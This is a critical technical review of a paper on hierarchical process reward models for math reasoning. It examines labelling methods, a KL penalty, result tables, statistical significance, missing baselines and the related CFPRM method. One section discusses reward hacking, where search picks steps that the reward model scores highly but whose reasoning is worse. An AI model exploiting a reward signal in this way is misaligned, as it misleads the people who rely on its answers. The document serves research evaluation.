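The increase in variance is harder to call small. Wang and colleagues assume a "sufficiently large" number of children, but the relative increase with $N$ children is $1/(N-1)$, which is 25% for five children, 20% for six and 1% for 101. But the scores were already noisy. If each of five children is equally likely to score 0 or 1, the standard deviation of their average is 0.22 before compression and 0.25 after it.

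Are siblings independent? If the policy model samples each next step separately from the same text, they are independent given that text. A tree search can break this, for example by asking for next steps that differ from each other. It also usually spends more samples below promising nodes, so that some children's scores rest on far more trajectories than others'. If any two siblings have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average becomes

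$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and five children, removing one raises the variance by about 4% instead of 25%. So if the correlation is positive, HNC adds less noise than Wang and colleagues calculate, but the original score was also much less reliable than $\sigma^2/N$ implies.

It's not clear why extra noise should help. The usual training loss for a PRM is linear in the label, so noise that averages to zero doesn't change the expected loss of any prediction. The best prediction stays the same, but the training signal is less steady. If the labels are first rounded to 0 or 1, noise can also push a score across the threshold. Random label noise sometimes acts as a mild regulariser, discouraging a model from memorising its training data, so it could help, but the variance formula doesn't show that it does.

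Other work on Monte Carlo labels removes noise instead of adding it. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models quickly overfit noisy labels, and that its noise-tolerant training raised a PRM's F1 score on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* keeps only examples on which the Monte Carlo label and a language-model judge agree, and reports better performance from less data. Much of the noise in these studies is systematic, such as credit for errors that the policy model later repairs, so they don't directly test the random noise that HNC adds. But they make it more likely that any benefit of HNC comes from the merged text rather than the noise.

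In Luo and colleagues' tree, a branch can merge several consecutive steps, but they trained their PRM only on branches that cover a single step.

### What the labels cost

The tree search took about 2,457 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. HNC took about 30 minutes on ordinary processors and gave the HRM roughly 30% more training samples than the PRM. Training time rose by 43%, from about 84 GPU-hours to 120. This is more than the increase in samples, perhaps because merged steps are longer.

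Wang and colleagues call the extra 36 GPU-hours negligible, and they are small relative to the search, at about 1.5% of its compute. HNC needs so little compute because it samples nothing new. Every merged example reuses a trajectory and a score from the search, but this also means HNC can't correct a score that is wrong because the tree was too small.

The labelling itself can also be done with less computation. Ding and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and labelled steps only in solutions with wrong final answers, on problems that the model usually solves, because they had found its labels to be more reliable there. This took 6% of the computation of the standard method.

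All of these methods need problems with known answers. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation, since it rules out open-ended tasks.

### Training the policy model on the search results

A search tree also contains many correct solutions, which can serve as training data for the policy model. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) uses them in a repeating loop. A reward model guides the search, then the policy model trains on the trajectories that reach the right answer, and the reward model trains on scores taken from the tree. The next search uses both improved models.

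In a simpler self-training step, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on reasoning with a Monte Carlo score above 0.9. They trained one model on reasoning from the PRM's training set and another on reasoning from the HRM's. They used ordinary fine-tuning because they lacked the computing power for reinforcement learning.

The 0.9 threshold is strict for a small tree. A node with six final answers below it passes only if all six are correct, since five out of six is 0.83. If every step of a trajectory has to pass, the filter removes most trajectories that contain a repaired error, because the step with the error rarely scores above 0.9. The policy model would then train on few examples of the self-correction that the HRM is meant to reward.

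Their first attempts used only the standard language-modelling loss, $L_{\text{LM}}$, which rewards the model for predicting the training text. The loss on held-out data kept falling, but the model quickly lost its general abilities. They therefore added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities $P$ have moved from those of a reference model, $Q$:

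$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \log D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The logarithm brings the divergence into the same range as the language-modelling loss. That loss stayed between 0 and 12, while the divergence could reach about 20,000, so an unscaled penalty would have dominated the total loss. The logarithm of 20,000 is 9.9.

The logarithm also makes the pull towards the reference model weaken as the new model moves away, because the gradient of $\lambda \log D$ is $(\lambda/D)\nabla D$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the effective weight on the divergence is 50 when $D = 0.01$ and 0.000025 when $D = 20{,}000$, so the penalty strongly resists the first small changes but hardly restrains a model that has already drifted far. The penalty also goes to minus infinity when the two models are identical, as they are at the start if the reference is the original model, so an implementation needs a safeguard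 there.

Wang and colleagues tried three values of $\lambda$. At 0.001 the divergence rose to about 20,000 within a few iterations, at 10 the model learned slowly, and 0.5 gave a workable balance. All three runs used the logarithm, so they show only that the weight matters, although Wang and colleagues cite the first run as evidence that the logarithm is necessary. A plain KL penalty with a small weight would have been the natural comparison.

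To test the fine-tuned models, Wang and colleagues ran step-level search on PRM800K problems with ten values of N, from 2 to 512. Averaging their accuracies over those ten values gives:

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy when the PRM selects steps | Accuracy when the HRM selects steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.3% | 67.2% |
| From the PRM's training set | 64.5% | 68.8% |
| From the HRM's training set | 66.4% | 71.0% |

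Fine-tuning adds about two points with the PRM's data and four with the HRM's. These gains are small for this test, which seems to have had only 90 problems, since every accuracy Wang and colleagues report for it is a multiple of 1/90, up to rounding. One problem is worth 1.1 points, and a single accuracy near 70% has a standard error of almost 5 points. Averaging over N helps less than it seems to, because the same problems are used each time.

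The ranking of the two fine-tuned models isn't stable either. When the HRM selects steps at N = 512, the model trained on the PRM's data scores 80.0% and the one trained on the HRM's data scores 78.9%, a difference of one problem. At N = 2, where the reward model has the least influence, fine-tuning makes little difference. The original model scores 47.7% with the PRM and 50.0% with the HRM, while the model trained on the HRM's data scores 51.1% with the PRM and 48.9% with the HRM. Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy without a reward model, which would be the most direct measure of whether the policy model itself had improved.

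## Does it choose better answers than pure process or pure outcome models?

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, search with the HRM usually finds more correct answers than search with a PRM trained on the same solutions. The lead is at most about 20 percentage points with human labels and averages about 4 points with labels from tree search. Only the human-label experiment includes an ORM. For the two Qwen policy models, though, search with the HRM never reaches the accuracy that the models' developers report for a single answer without a reward model.

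### Results with human labels

Wang and colleagues trained all three reward models on phase 1 of PRM800K. They prompted the policy model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, to put its final answer under a fixed heading so that a script could find it. The ORM picked one of N complete trajectories, while the PRM and the HRM picked one of N candidates at every step.

| N | ORM | PRM | HRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
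| 2 | 62.2% | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| 4 | 67.7% | 64.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 65.5% | 61.1% | 74.4% |
| 16 | 65.5% | 58.8% | 80.0% |
| 24 | 63.3% | 57.7% | 80.0% |

With two candidates, the PRM and the HRM perform almost equally well. The PRM then gets worse with each increase in the number of candidates, while the HRM mostly improves. From four candidates onward, the PRM also performs worse than the ORM, the reverse of what Lightman and colleagues found at OpenAI.

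The HRM stands out in this table because its accuracy rises as N grows. Wang and colleagues describe its accuracy as stable, and say that accuracy with the ORM and the PRM fluctuates and falls. They are right about the PRM, but the ORM's accuracy ends one point above where it started and varies over the narrowest range of the three (5.5 points, against 8.9 for the HRM and 12.3 for the PRM).

### Results with tree-search labels

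In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a new PRM and a new HRM on labels from tree search and tested them with three policy models, with N up to 512. The third policy model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, comes from a different developer. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 90, which appears to be the size of the test set.

| N | DeepSeek 7B, PRM | DeepSeek 7B, HRM | Qwen 72B, PRM | Qwen 72B, HRM | Qwen 7B, PRM | Qwen 7B, HRM |
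| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 28 | 28 | 21 | 26 | 43 | 45 |
| 4 | 39 | 35 | 31 | 33 | 42 | 51 |
| 8 | 34 | 40 | 37 | 33 | 54 | 59 |
| 16 | 41 | 41 | 38 | 44 | 49 | 54 |
| 24 | 37 | 41 | 44 | 46 | 57 | 60 |
| 32 | 41 | 38 | 47 | 55 | 61 | 64 |
| 64 | 42 | 48 | 54 | 56 | 66 | 64 |
| 128 | 40 | 47 | 51 | 55 | 61 | 69 |
| 256 | 34 | 41 | 60 | 64 | 63 | 70 |
| 512 | 34 | 45 | 63 | 65 | 65 | 69 |

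The HRM leads in 24 of the 30 comparisons, trails in four and ties in two. Averaged over the ten values of N, its lead is 3.8 points with DeepSeek's model, 3.4 with the 72B Qwen model and 4.9 with the 7B one.

Wang and colleagues again claim that the HRM is more stable, but the results again show little sign of it. The HRM's curves are higher than the PRM's but hardly smoother. Each curve has nine moves from one N to the next, and across the three policy models, accuracy drops in eight of the 27 moves with the PRM and in six with the HRM.

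Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on two public test sets with the 7B Qwen policy model. They don't state which labels these reward models were trained on, but the accuracies resemble those of the tree-search experiment.

| Test set | Scorer | N = 2 | N = 64 | N = 512 | Mean over ten values of N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | PRM | 46.8% | 65.6% | 68.8% | 62.7% |
| | HRM | 49.0% | 74.2% | 73.6% | 66.8% |
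| GSM8K | PRM | 78.4% | 90.5% | 91.8% | 88.0% |
| | HRM | 78.4% | 90.7% | 92.6% | 88.2% |

On MATH500, the HRM leads at every N. On GSM8K, it leads at seven values of N, trails at two and ties at one, with an average difference of a quarter of a point. Wang and colleagues say the difference is small because a strong policy model can usually solve GSM8K problems within three steps, which leaves little multi-step coherence to evaluate. This is plausible, but they offered the explanation after the result and didn't test it, for example by sorting the MATH500 problems by number of steps.

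Wang and colleagues call both GSM8K and MATH500 out-of-domain. GSM8K is, since it tests school arithmetic rather than competition problems. But MATH500 comes from the same source as the PRM800K questions, the MATH dataset, and consists of the 500 problems that OpenAI held out when it built PRM800K. If Wang and colleagues kept OpenAI's split, their 90 test problems are part of MATH500, and the two results overlap. MATH500 is then best read as a larger version of the same test, which is still useful because 90 problems are very few.

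### How much could be chance?

Wang and colleagues don't state the number of PRM800K test problems. The accuracies suggest there were 90, as they did for the self-training test. All 75 accuracies in the two main experiments equal a whole number divided by 90, truncated to three digits. A random three-digit decimal would fit about one time in eleven. Averaging repeated runs on a smaller set, such as three runs on 30 problems, would produce the same pattern, but they mention no repeated runs.

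For two accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$ on $n$ problems each, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}.$$

A difference of less than two standard errors is usually weak evidence. Applied to the main comparisons, the formula gives:

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels, N = 24, HRM minus PRM | 22.2 points (20 problems) | 6.7 | 3.3 |
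| Human labels, N = 24, HRM minus ORM | 16.7 points (15 problems) | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Human labels, PRM at N = 2 minus PRM at N = 24 | 12.2 points (11 problems) | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| Tree labels, DeepSeek-Math-7B, N = 512, HRM minus PRM | 12.2 points (11 problems) | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| Tree labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, N = 512, HRM minus PRM | 4.4 points (4 problems) | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| MATH500, N = 64, HRM minus PRM | 8.6 points (43 problems) | 2.9 | 3.0 |
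| MATH500, N = 512, HRM minus PRM | 4.8 points (24 problems) | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K, N = 512, HRM minus PRM | 0.8 points | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The formula treats the two sets of results as independent, but both reward models faced the same problems. A paired test accounts for this by counting only the problems on which they differ. If the HRM solves $b$ problems that the PRM misses, and the PRM solves $c$ that the HRM misses, the test statistic is $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$. At N = 24 with human labels, $b-c=20$, and $c$ can't exceed 18 because the HRM missed only 18 problems. The statistic is therefore between 2.7 (if $c=18$) and 4.5 (if $c=0$), so chance in the choice of problems is a poor explanation for this gap.

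None of the 30 tree-search differences reaches two standard errors by the formula above (the DeepSeek one at N = 512 comes closest), but most of them favour the HRM. If the 28 comparisons without a tie were independent coin tosses, at least 24 would favour the HRM about once in 11,000 tries. But they aren't independent, because they all use the same test problems and the same two reward models. If one training run happened to produce a slightly better scorer, that scorer would lead in most of the table.

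Wang and colleagues report results from what seems to be one trained PRM and one trained HRM for each kind of label. This limits the evidence more than the number of problems does. The results are decent evidence that these particular HRMs select better steps than these particular PRMs, at least on MATH-type problems, where the MATH500 results are the firmest. They are much weaker evidence about whether another trained pair would rank in the same order.

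There is also a reason to expect variation between runs. On PRM800K, Wang and colleagues often saw training halt with an error about the "loss scale", a multiplier that keeps small gradients from vanishing in low-precision arithmetic. They took the error as a sign that the precision was too low for stable training and fixed it by capping the size of the gradient at 0.01, a very tight limit. Even if the fix worked perfectly well, training that needs it is worth running more than once. Five runs each of the tree-label PRM and HRM would take about 1,020 GPU-hours, less than half of what the tree search took.

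The published version adds a paragraph on "statistical robustness", absent from the preprint, which argues that the evaluation already averages out random variation. It first cites the size of the data: about 1,000 test problems in GSM8K, 500 in MATH500 and over 800,000 annotated steps in PRM800K. The last number is irrelevant because it counts steps that people labelled in solutions from OpenAI's model, whereas each accuracy is the share of test problems solved, and there seem to be 90 of those.

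The search keeps only one candidate at each step. With 512 candidates and six steps, it examines 3,072 steps and follows one path to one answer, which is right or wrong. This contradicts the paragraph's other argument, that N candidates at each step form an exponentially large search tree and the search therefore works like an average over many random seeds. A large N makes the outcome on a given problem depend less on a single lucky draw, but it doesn't add test problems or repeat the reward model's training.

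Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) answered yes in the *Responsible NLP Checklist*, a form published alongside the paper, when asked whether they reported descriptive statistics such as error bars and made clear whether results came from a single run. The four experimental sections they cite contain no error bars and don't state the number of runs. They also answered yes when asked whether they reported the number of examples and the split between training and test data.

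At an accuracy around 70%, a lead of 4 points equals two standard errors only with about 1,000 problems. If results for each problem are published, others can run the paired test, which needs fewer.

### Is the comparison with the ORM fair?

The ORM differs from the PRM and the HRM in how it is used as well as in its labels. It ranks finished solutions, while the other two guide the policy model at every step. Both methods generate a similar amount of text, since N candidates for each of $T$ steps add up to about N full solutions. But step-level search can drop a bad step immediately and continue from a better one, while an ORM can only choose among complete solutions. A gap between the HRM and the ORM could therefore come from the scorer, the search, or both.

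The two would be easy to separate. All three models could rank the same N complete trajectories, as in OpenAI's comparison, with a stated rule for aggregating the step scores. Or the step-level search could include the ORM if its training covered every step, as it did for Uesato and colleagues' ORM.

The ORM also had little training data, because Wang and colleagues trained it only on complete trajectories from phase 1. If the record described earlier is typical, with 35 rated candidates per solution, the 40,000 labels in phase 1 come from only about 1,100 solutions. Since 85.1% of phase 1 solutions end in a correct answer, only around 170 would be incorrect. An ORM can normally train on a very large number of solutions because its labels are inexpensive, but this one was restricted to a small set, which makes sense only when humans have to label each step.

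The HRM's lead of 3 to 17 points over the ORM therefore comes from a comparison with a small ORM, trained on too little data, in a different kind of search. The tree-search experiments would have been the natural place to test a stronger ORM, since every trajectory in the tree has an outcome label, but they don't include one.

### Why does the PRM get worse?

In the human-label experiment, about half of the final gap between the HRM and the PRM comes from the PRM getting worse. The HRM solves seven more problems at N = 24 than at N = 2, while the PRM solves eleven fewer.

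The tree-search experiment suggests that this decline is not a general fault of PRMs that the HRM was designed to fix. With the same 72B policy model and the same range of N, the PRM trained on tree-search labels improves from 21 problems to 44, and it continues to improve up to N = 512. It also improves with the 7B Qwen model. It declines only with DeepSeek's model, from 42 problems at N = 64 to 34 at N = 512, and the HRM declines there too, from 48 to 45, with a low of 41 in between.

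Scoring single steps therefore doesn't by itself make accuracy fall as N grows. Something about the human-label set-up seems to be responsible, but it may not be the labels themselves. The steps in PRM800K are also shorter than the steps at test time. The tree-search experiment avoids this mismatch by marking steps with the same "Step X" tags in training and testing, and there the HRM's average lead is under 5 points. This fits the suspicion that merged steps helped mainly by resembling the longer test passages, although the experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

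Answer formatting complicates the comparison between the two experiments. In the tree-search experiment, the 72B policy model starts at only 21 or 26 problems solved out of 90, and it does worse than the 7B model at every N with either scorer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the answer format. The policy model had to finish in at most six steps and mark each one with a tag, but the 72B model often departed from that template, so the script couldn't find its answer. With more candidates, there is a greater chance that at least one follows the template, and a scorer trained only on well-formed steps may prefer it. If so, part of the improvement with N comes from following the format more often, which could hide a decline in the quality of the reasoning.

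### Search against a single answer

*Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by the developers of the two Qwen models, gives the figure that Wang and colleagues left out, accuracy without a reward model. It reports greedy accuracy, where the model writes a single answer and always takes its most probable next token. It also reports accuracy for majority voting over eight answers and for best-of-8 with the developers' own reward model.

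| Policy model and test set | Greedy | Majority of 8 | Best of 8 with Qwen's reward model | Step-level search with the HRM, N = 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 83.6% | 87.1% | 88.5% | 73.6% (MATH500) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 95.2% | 96.7% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B, MATH | 85.9% | 88.6% | 89.8% | 72.2% (PRM800K problems) |

The 7B model scores 10 points lower with a search that examines up to 512 candidates for every step than it does answering once. The test sets differ slightly, since MATH500 is a sample that OpenAI drew at random from MATH's test problems. But a greedy accuracy of 83.6% should vary by only about 1.7 points (one standard error) between such samples, which is too little to explain a 10-point gap.

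The 72B model comes closer to greedy decoding in the human-label experiment, where its best result with the HRM is 80.0%, or 5.9 points lower. With 90 problems, that gap is about 1.6 standard errors, so the two may be equally accurate. The PRM (57.7%) and the ORM (63.3%) score far lower in the same experiment.

DeepSeek-Math-7B is the exception. The Qwen report gives 52.4% on MATH for the version trained with reinforcement learning, while search with the HRM peaks at 53.3% and falls to 50.0% at N = 512. Wang and colleagues don't specify which version they used, and the base version is much weaker.

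Choosing among hundreds of candidates gives worse results than not choosing at all, mostly, it seems, because the set-up had already weakened the policy models before any reward model was applied. With N = 2, where selection has little influence, the 7B model gets 49.0% on MATH500 with the HRM and 46.8% with the PRM, although it normally solves five problems in six.

The ORM's results allow a cleaner check on the 72B model, because with two complete solutions there is a floor that no selector can fall below. If both solutions are right, even the worst possible ORM picks a right one. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the policy model solves problem $i$, and $\bar p$ the average over problems. Both solutions are right with probability $p_i^2$, and

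$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^2 \;\ge\; \bar p^{\,2}.$$

At the published accuracy of 85.9%, the floor is $0.859^2$, or 73.8%. The ORM got 62.2%, about 2.5 standard errors lower. So the policy model's accuracy in this experiment was probably well below the published figure, however bad the ORM was. Possible reasons include the required format, random sampling instead of greedy decoding, or a harder set of problems.

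The comparison between the PRM and the HRM still has some value, since both worked under the same handicap. But the HRM's lead shows only that search with the HRM recovered more of the lost accuracy than search with the PRM. Nobody has yet shown that the HRM adds anything to a Qwen policy model that answers in its normal format. Accuracy at N = 1 in the format used for the comparison is also missing. The choice of scorer makes no difference at N = 1, so this figure would give both models a common baseline and show how much each one contributes.

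### The missing competitors

The most serious omission among the baselines is majority voting, which needs no reward model, labels or training. With eight votes, the 7B model scores 87.1% on MATH, while step-level search with the HRM at N = 8 scores 61.2% on MATH500.

A strong outcome model also exists for these policy models. The Qwen team trained it on about 618,000 problems with six answers each. They marked each answer right or wrong by checking its final result, and the training loss taught the model to score right answers above wrong ones. When it chooses among eight complete solutions from the 7B model, it reaches 88.5% on MATH. The comparison with a 1.5B HRM isn't even, because the Qwen model had far more training data than Wang and colleagues' reward models and its candidates came in the policy model's usual format. But someone using Qwen2.5-Math would have this outcome model available,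 and its result suggests the opposite of the ORM column in the human-label experiment.

Wang and colleagues also do not compare the HRM with a PRM that somebody else trained. They trained both PRMs in their tables themselves, using the HRM's data without the merged steps. This is the right control for the effect of merging, but it doesn't show how good the HRM is compared with other PRMs. An HRM that beats their PRM by 4 points may still be weak if that PRM is unusually weak.

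### From reward hacking to stability

In the second version of the preprint, from March 2025, Wang and colleagues concluded from the human-label experiment that the HRM "is the most robust to reward hacking". In the version published in July 2026, they reported the same 15 accuracies but concluded instead that the HRM gives "the most stable and reliable reward evaluations". They added that the HRM is meant for evaluating trajectories, not for directly optimising the policy model. The abstract still presents reward hacking in PRMs as the motivation for the design.

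Dropping the earlier claim was sensible, because no policy model in these experiments was trained against a reward model, so none could learn to exploit one. But the claim had some support, since search can exploit a reward model's flaws without any learning. The highest score among 24 candidates is on average higher than the highest among two, so if accuracy falls as N rises, the search is picking steps with higher scores but worse reasoning. Accuracy falls this way with the human-label PRM but not with the HRM.

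That evidence comes from one pair of reward models, tested at five values of N up to 24. The tree-label PRM shows no such decline with the two Qwen policy models, even at N = 512, so the decline behind the original claim did not recur when the HRM was compared with a PRM trained on different labels. A direct test would track the scores of the chosen steps along with accuracy, or train a policy model against each reward model and see when its reasoning starts to deteriorate.

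No independent team seems to have published a replication. The closest work is *Datarus-R1* (2025), which describes a language model for data analysis and includes an HRM built on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B. Its labeling rule is stricter than Wang and colleagues': a sequence that contains an error is positive only if the error is corrected, whereas their rule requires only a good last step. Because the model, labels and task all differ, this work can't confirm or refute Wang and colleagues' accuracies on mathematics.

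## Does the gain come from merging steps?

Merging steps seems to help a little, but probably not by teaching the model about repairs. The best evidence comes from CFPRM, a separate but nearly identical method released two months before the HRM in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Hu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025). Like the HRM, CFPRM joins neighbouring steps for training, labels the joined text by its last step, and scores single steps at inference. But it merges steps to deal with redundancy, not errors. In the paper's example, the first three steps of a solution are all correct but repeat the same reasoning.

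### How CFPRM merges steps

CFPRM starts from a trajectory whose steps already have labels and from a maximum window size, $C_{\max}$.

1. Set the window size $C$ to $C_{\max}$.
2. Divide the trajectory into windows of $C$ consecutive steps and join the steps in each window.
3. Give each joined piece the label of its last step and add it to the training set.
4. Reduce $C$ by one and repeat, down to $C = 1$, which gives the original single steps.

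Training then goes through the examples in the same order, from the largest windows to single steps.

The example solution has seven steps, of which steps 4 and 7 are wrong, and the policy model recovers in step 5. With $C = 4$, steps 1 to 4 become one negative example and the next window starts at step 5, so the windows don't overlap. (The pseudocode specifies only "each window of size C", which could also mean overlapping windows.) With $C = 2$, the windows contain steps 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, so the error in step 4 and the recovery in step 5 never appear in the same merged example. The HRM merges every neighbouring pair, so it would include steps 4 and 5 together.

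### The window size as a dial

At $C = 1$, the training examples are those of an ordinary PRM. If $C$ equals the length of the trajectory, the only merged example is the whole solution with the label of its last step, which Hu and colleagues note acts as an ORM example. The window size therefore sets where training falls between process and outcome supervision. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM as a model that divides a trajectory into segments and gives each a reward, which likewise makes an ORM the trivial case with one segment.

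Monte Carlo sampling gives the last step a true outcome label, because nothing remains to sample after the final answer. A human may instead mark the last step correct when the answer is wrong, because the step can be sound in itself and still carry forward an earlier error.

The dial does less than it appears to if the model reads the earlier steps, and Hu and colleagues define their PRM's input as the question plus all steps so far. As with the HRM, a merged example then contains the same text and label as the ordinary example for its last step, apart from any boundary marks. Changing the window size mainly changes how often each label appears. With non-overlapping windows of every size up to $C_{\max}$, step $j$ appears

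$$w_j = \#\{C \le C_{\max} : C \text{ divides } j\}$$

times, ignoring any short window at the end. For $C_{\max} = 4$, steps 4 and 6 each count three times and steps 5 and 7 count once, although nothing about the reasoning makes step 6 more important than step 5. A window as long as the trajectory just adds one more copy of the last step's label.

A similar setting exists at search time, where it changes what the reward model scores. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a PRM to choose among candidates once every $g$ steps. At $g = 1$ this is beam search, which selects at every step and can keep several partial solutions, and when $g$ is the length of a solution it becomes best-of-N. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy model and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, $g = 3$ reached about 88% on MATH500 with a quarter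 of the compute that $g = 1$ needed to reach 87.5%. A weaker policy model, Llama-3.2-3B, did best on the same problems at $g = 1$.

Chen and colleagues also found that more than half of the score differences across two steps were below 1% of the score range. This fits Hu and colleagues' complaint about redundant steps, but it also suggests that using an ordinary PRM less often would be a simpler remedy.

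### What CFPRM gains

Hu and colleagues trained their reward models on PRM800K, starting from two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one general and one specialised in mathematics. They used three losses: binary cross-entropy, squared error, and a ranking loss that trains the PRM to score later correct steps above earlier ones and above wrong steps. Each PRM's base model also wrote 64 complete solutions per problem, from which the PRM chose the best of $N$, for $N = 8$, 16, 32 and 64. The table averages accuracy over these four values of $N$, with $C = 2$. GSM-Plus is a set of altered GSM8K problems.

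| Base model and loss | GSM-Plus, PRM | GSM-Plus, CFPRM | MATH500, PRM | MATH500, CFPRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General, cross-entropy | 67.6% | 68.7% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| General, squared error | 68.4% | 69.7% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| General, ranking | 67.5% | 69.1% | 75.3% | 76.4% |
| Mathematical, cross-entropy | 69.4% | 71.2% | 82.0% | 82.6% |
| Mathematical, squared error | 69.1% | 70.4% | 81.8% | 82.6% |
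| Mathematical, ranking | 71.3% | 71.8% | 84.1% | 85.0% |

All twelve averages rise, by 0.5 to 3.4 points, with a median gain of 1.1. The largest gain comes where the ordinary PRM was unusually weak, and it only raises that PRM to the level of the other two for the same base model.

These results are better evidence for merging than the HRM results in one respect, because they cover six trained pairs of models instead of one pair for each kind of label. If merging made no difference and the pairs were independent, all six would favour it about once in 64 tries. The average gain on GSM-Plus grows from about zero at N = 8 to 2.5 points at N = 64, while on MATH500 it stays near 1.3 points.

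Hu and colleagues report means of five runs but no measure of spread, and they don't say whether they retrained the PRM for each run. All 56 accuracies for GSM-Plus are multiples of 0.2 points, which would fit five runs on 100 problems or one run on 500. In either case, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 2 points. Merging at $C = 2$ also increases the number of training examples by up to 50%, but Hu and colleagues ran no control with the same number of examples.

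Hu and colleagues tried $C = 3$ and $C = 4$ with the mathematical base model only. Wider windows still helped in most cases, but at $C = 4$ the ranking-loss model was no better than its baseline on GSM-Plus and worse on MATH500. They suggest that this loss depends on relations between steps, which a wide window hides. For example, dividing an eight-step trajectory into windows of four leaves only two items to rank.

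Redundancy is not a convincing explanation for the gains. If repetition is the problem, wider windows should help more because they cover longer runs of it, yet Hu and colleagues recommend a window of 2 or 3. The redundant steps also stay in the training set as single-step examples. Hu and colleagues did not measure redundancy and list detecting and removing redundant steps as future work.

Error repair is even less likely to explain the gain, because PRM800K has almost no labelled repairs. CFPRM is therefore close to a test of merging without repairs, and it still shows a gain.

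### Other explanations for the HRM's lead

Wang and colleagues gave the HRM more training examples than the PRM, about 30% more in the tree-search version. If the HRM's lead comes from this extra training, repeating single-step examples should work as well as merging steps, and the benefit of merging should shrink once the PRM has trained enough.

Larger training sets improve PRMs. *R-PRM* (2025) reports that its F1 score on ProcessBench rose from 52.6 to 65.2 as the training set grew from 12,800 to 285,000 samples. That is about 2.8 points per doubling, or roughly 1 point for 30% more data. In *FreePRM* (2025), five times as much data raised the score from 49.1 to 53.0, a slower rate. Both studies added new examples, whereas merging reuses existing text, so these rates probably overestimate how much the HRM gains from its extra data.

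The content of the examples can matter more than their number. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), the score rose from 65.2 to 69.5 when 50,000 samples from another model were added to a set of 350,000. It fell slightly, to 68.75, when another 150,000 of the same kind were added.

If the model reads earlier steps, the HRM's merged examples double the weight of every label except the first in each trajectory. Because first steps are rarely wrong, this also raises the share of negative labels, though usually only slightly. In a ten-step trajectory with two bad steps, neither of them first, the share rises from 20% to 21%.

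Label balance can have a large effect in other settings. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write an analysis of each step before judging it. When they did not balance positive and negative examples, the 7-billion-parameter judge's ProcessBench score fell from 60.5 to 47.9. But reinforcement learning rewarded that judge for guessing the more common label, so a supervised classifier such as the HRM may be less sensitive to label balance.

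*Athena* (2025) reports that repeating examples with negative labels improves a PRM, and so does starting its training from an ORM. The second result suggests that CFPRM's coarse-to-fine order may account for part of its gain, but Hu and colleagues didn't compare it with a shuffled order. *FreePRM* found that performance depends on the weight of the last step's label, with worse results once that weight went much above 3.

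Merging steps may help by making a reward model more tolerant of different step boundaries. Researchers don't agree on what counts as a step. *TRACES* (2026) describes four common approaches: cutting at tokens or sentences, cutting at paragraph breaks, having the policy model write special markers, and asking a model to divide the finished text. According to Zheng and colleagues, an awkward cut can make a PRM penalise valid reasoning. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, line breaks separate "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" from the equation that follows. A reward model can judge the two pieces once they are merged.

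If this explains the HRM's lead, merging pairs of correct steps should be enough to produce the lead, which should be largest when training and test steps differ in length. The lengths do differ with human labels, and the HRM's lead is larger there, which fits the second prediction.

Experiments on step boundaries give less support. In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) cut steps where the policy model was unsure of the next token. To test how much the scoring position mattered, they scored solutions at five random positions instead of the usual ones and compared best-of-64 accuracy. For four PRMs, including two trained by other teams, accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, and for one of them it rose. Ordinary PRMs therefore seem fairly insensitive to boundary placement when they rank complete solutions. An effect of that size could account for much of CFPRM's gain but not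 for a lead of 20 points, unless step-level search is far more sensitive to boundaries.

Xiong and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of step boundaries in training. They taught the policy model to divide its own reasoning into coherent chunks, which reduced the number of steps in the training data from 5.46 million to 3.46 million. The table shows ProcessBench scores for 1.5-billion-parameter judges under two rules for turning Monte Carlo scores into labels. The absolute rule gives hard labels, while the relative rule compares the success rate before and after the step.

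| Training method and label rule | Steps cut at line breaks | Coherent chunks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised, absolute | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Supervised, relative | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, absolute | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, relative | 31.0 | 36.2 |

The supervised classifiers, which most closely match the HRM, perform no better or worse with better boundaries and 37% fewer steps. The judges trained by reinforcement learning gain 4 to 5 points. The chunks replaced the finer steps, so the experiment doesn't test a mixture of the two, which the HRM uses.

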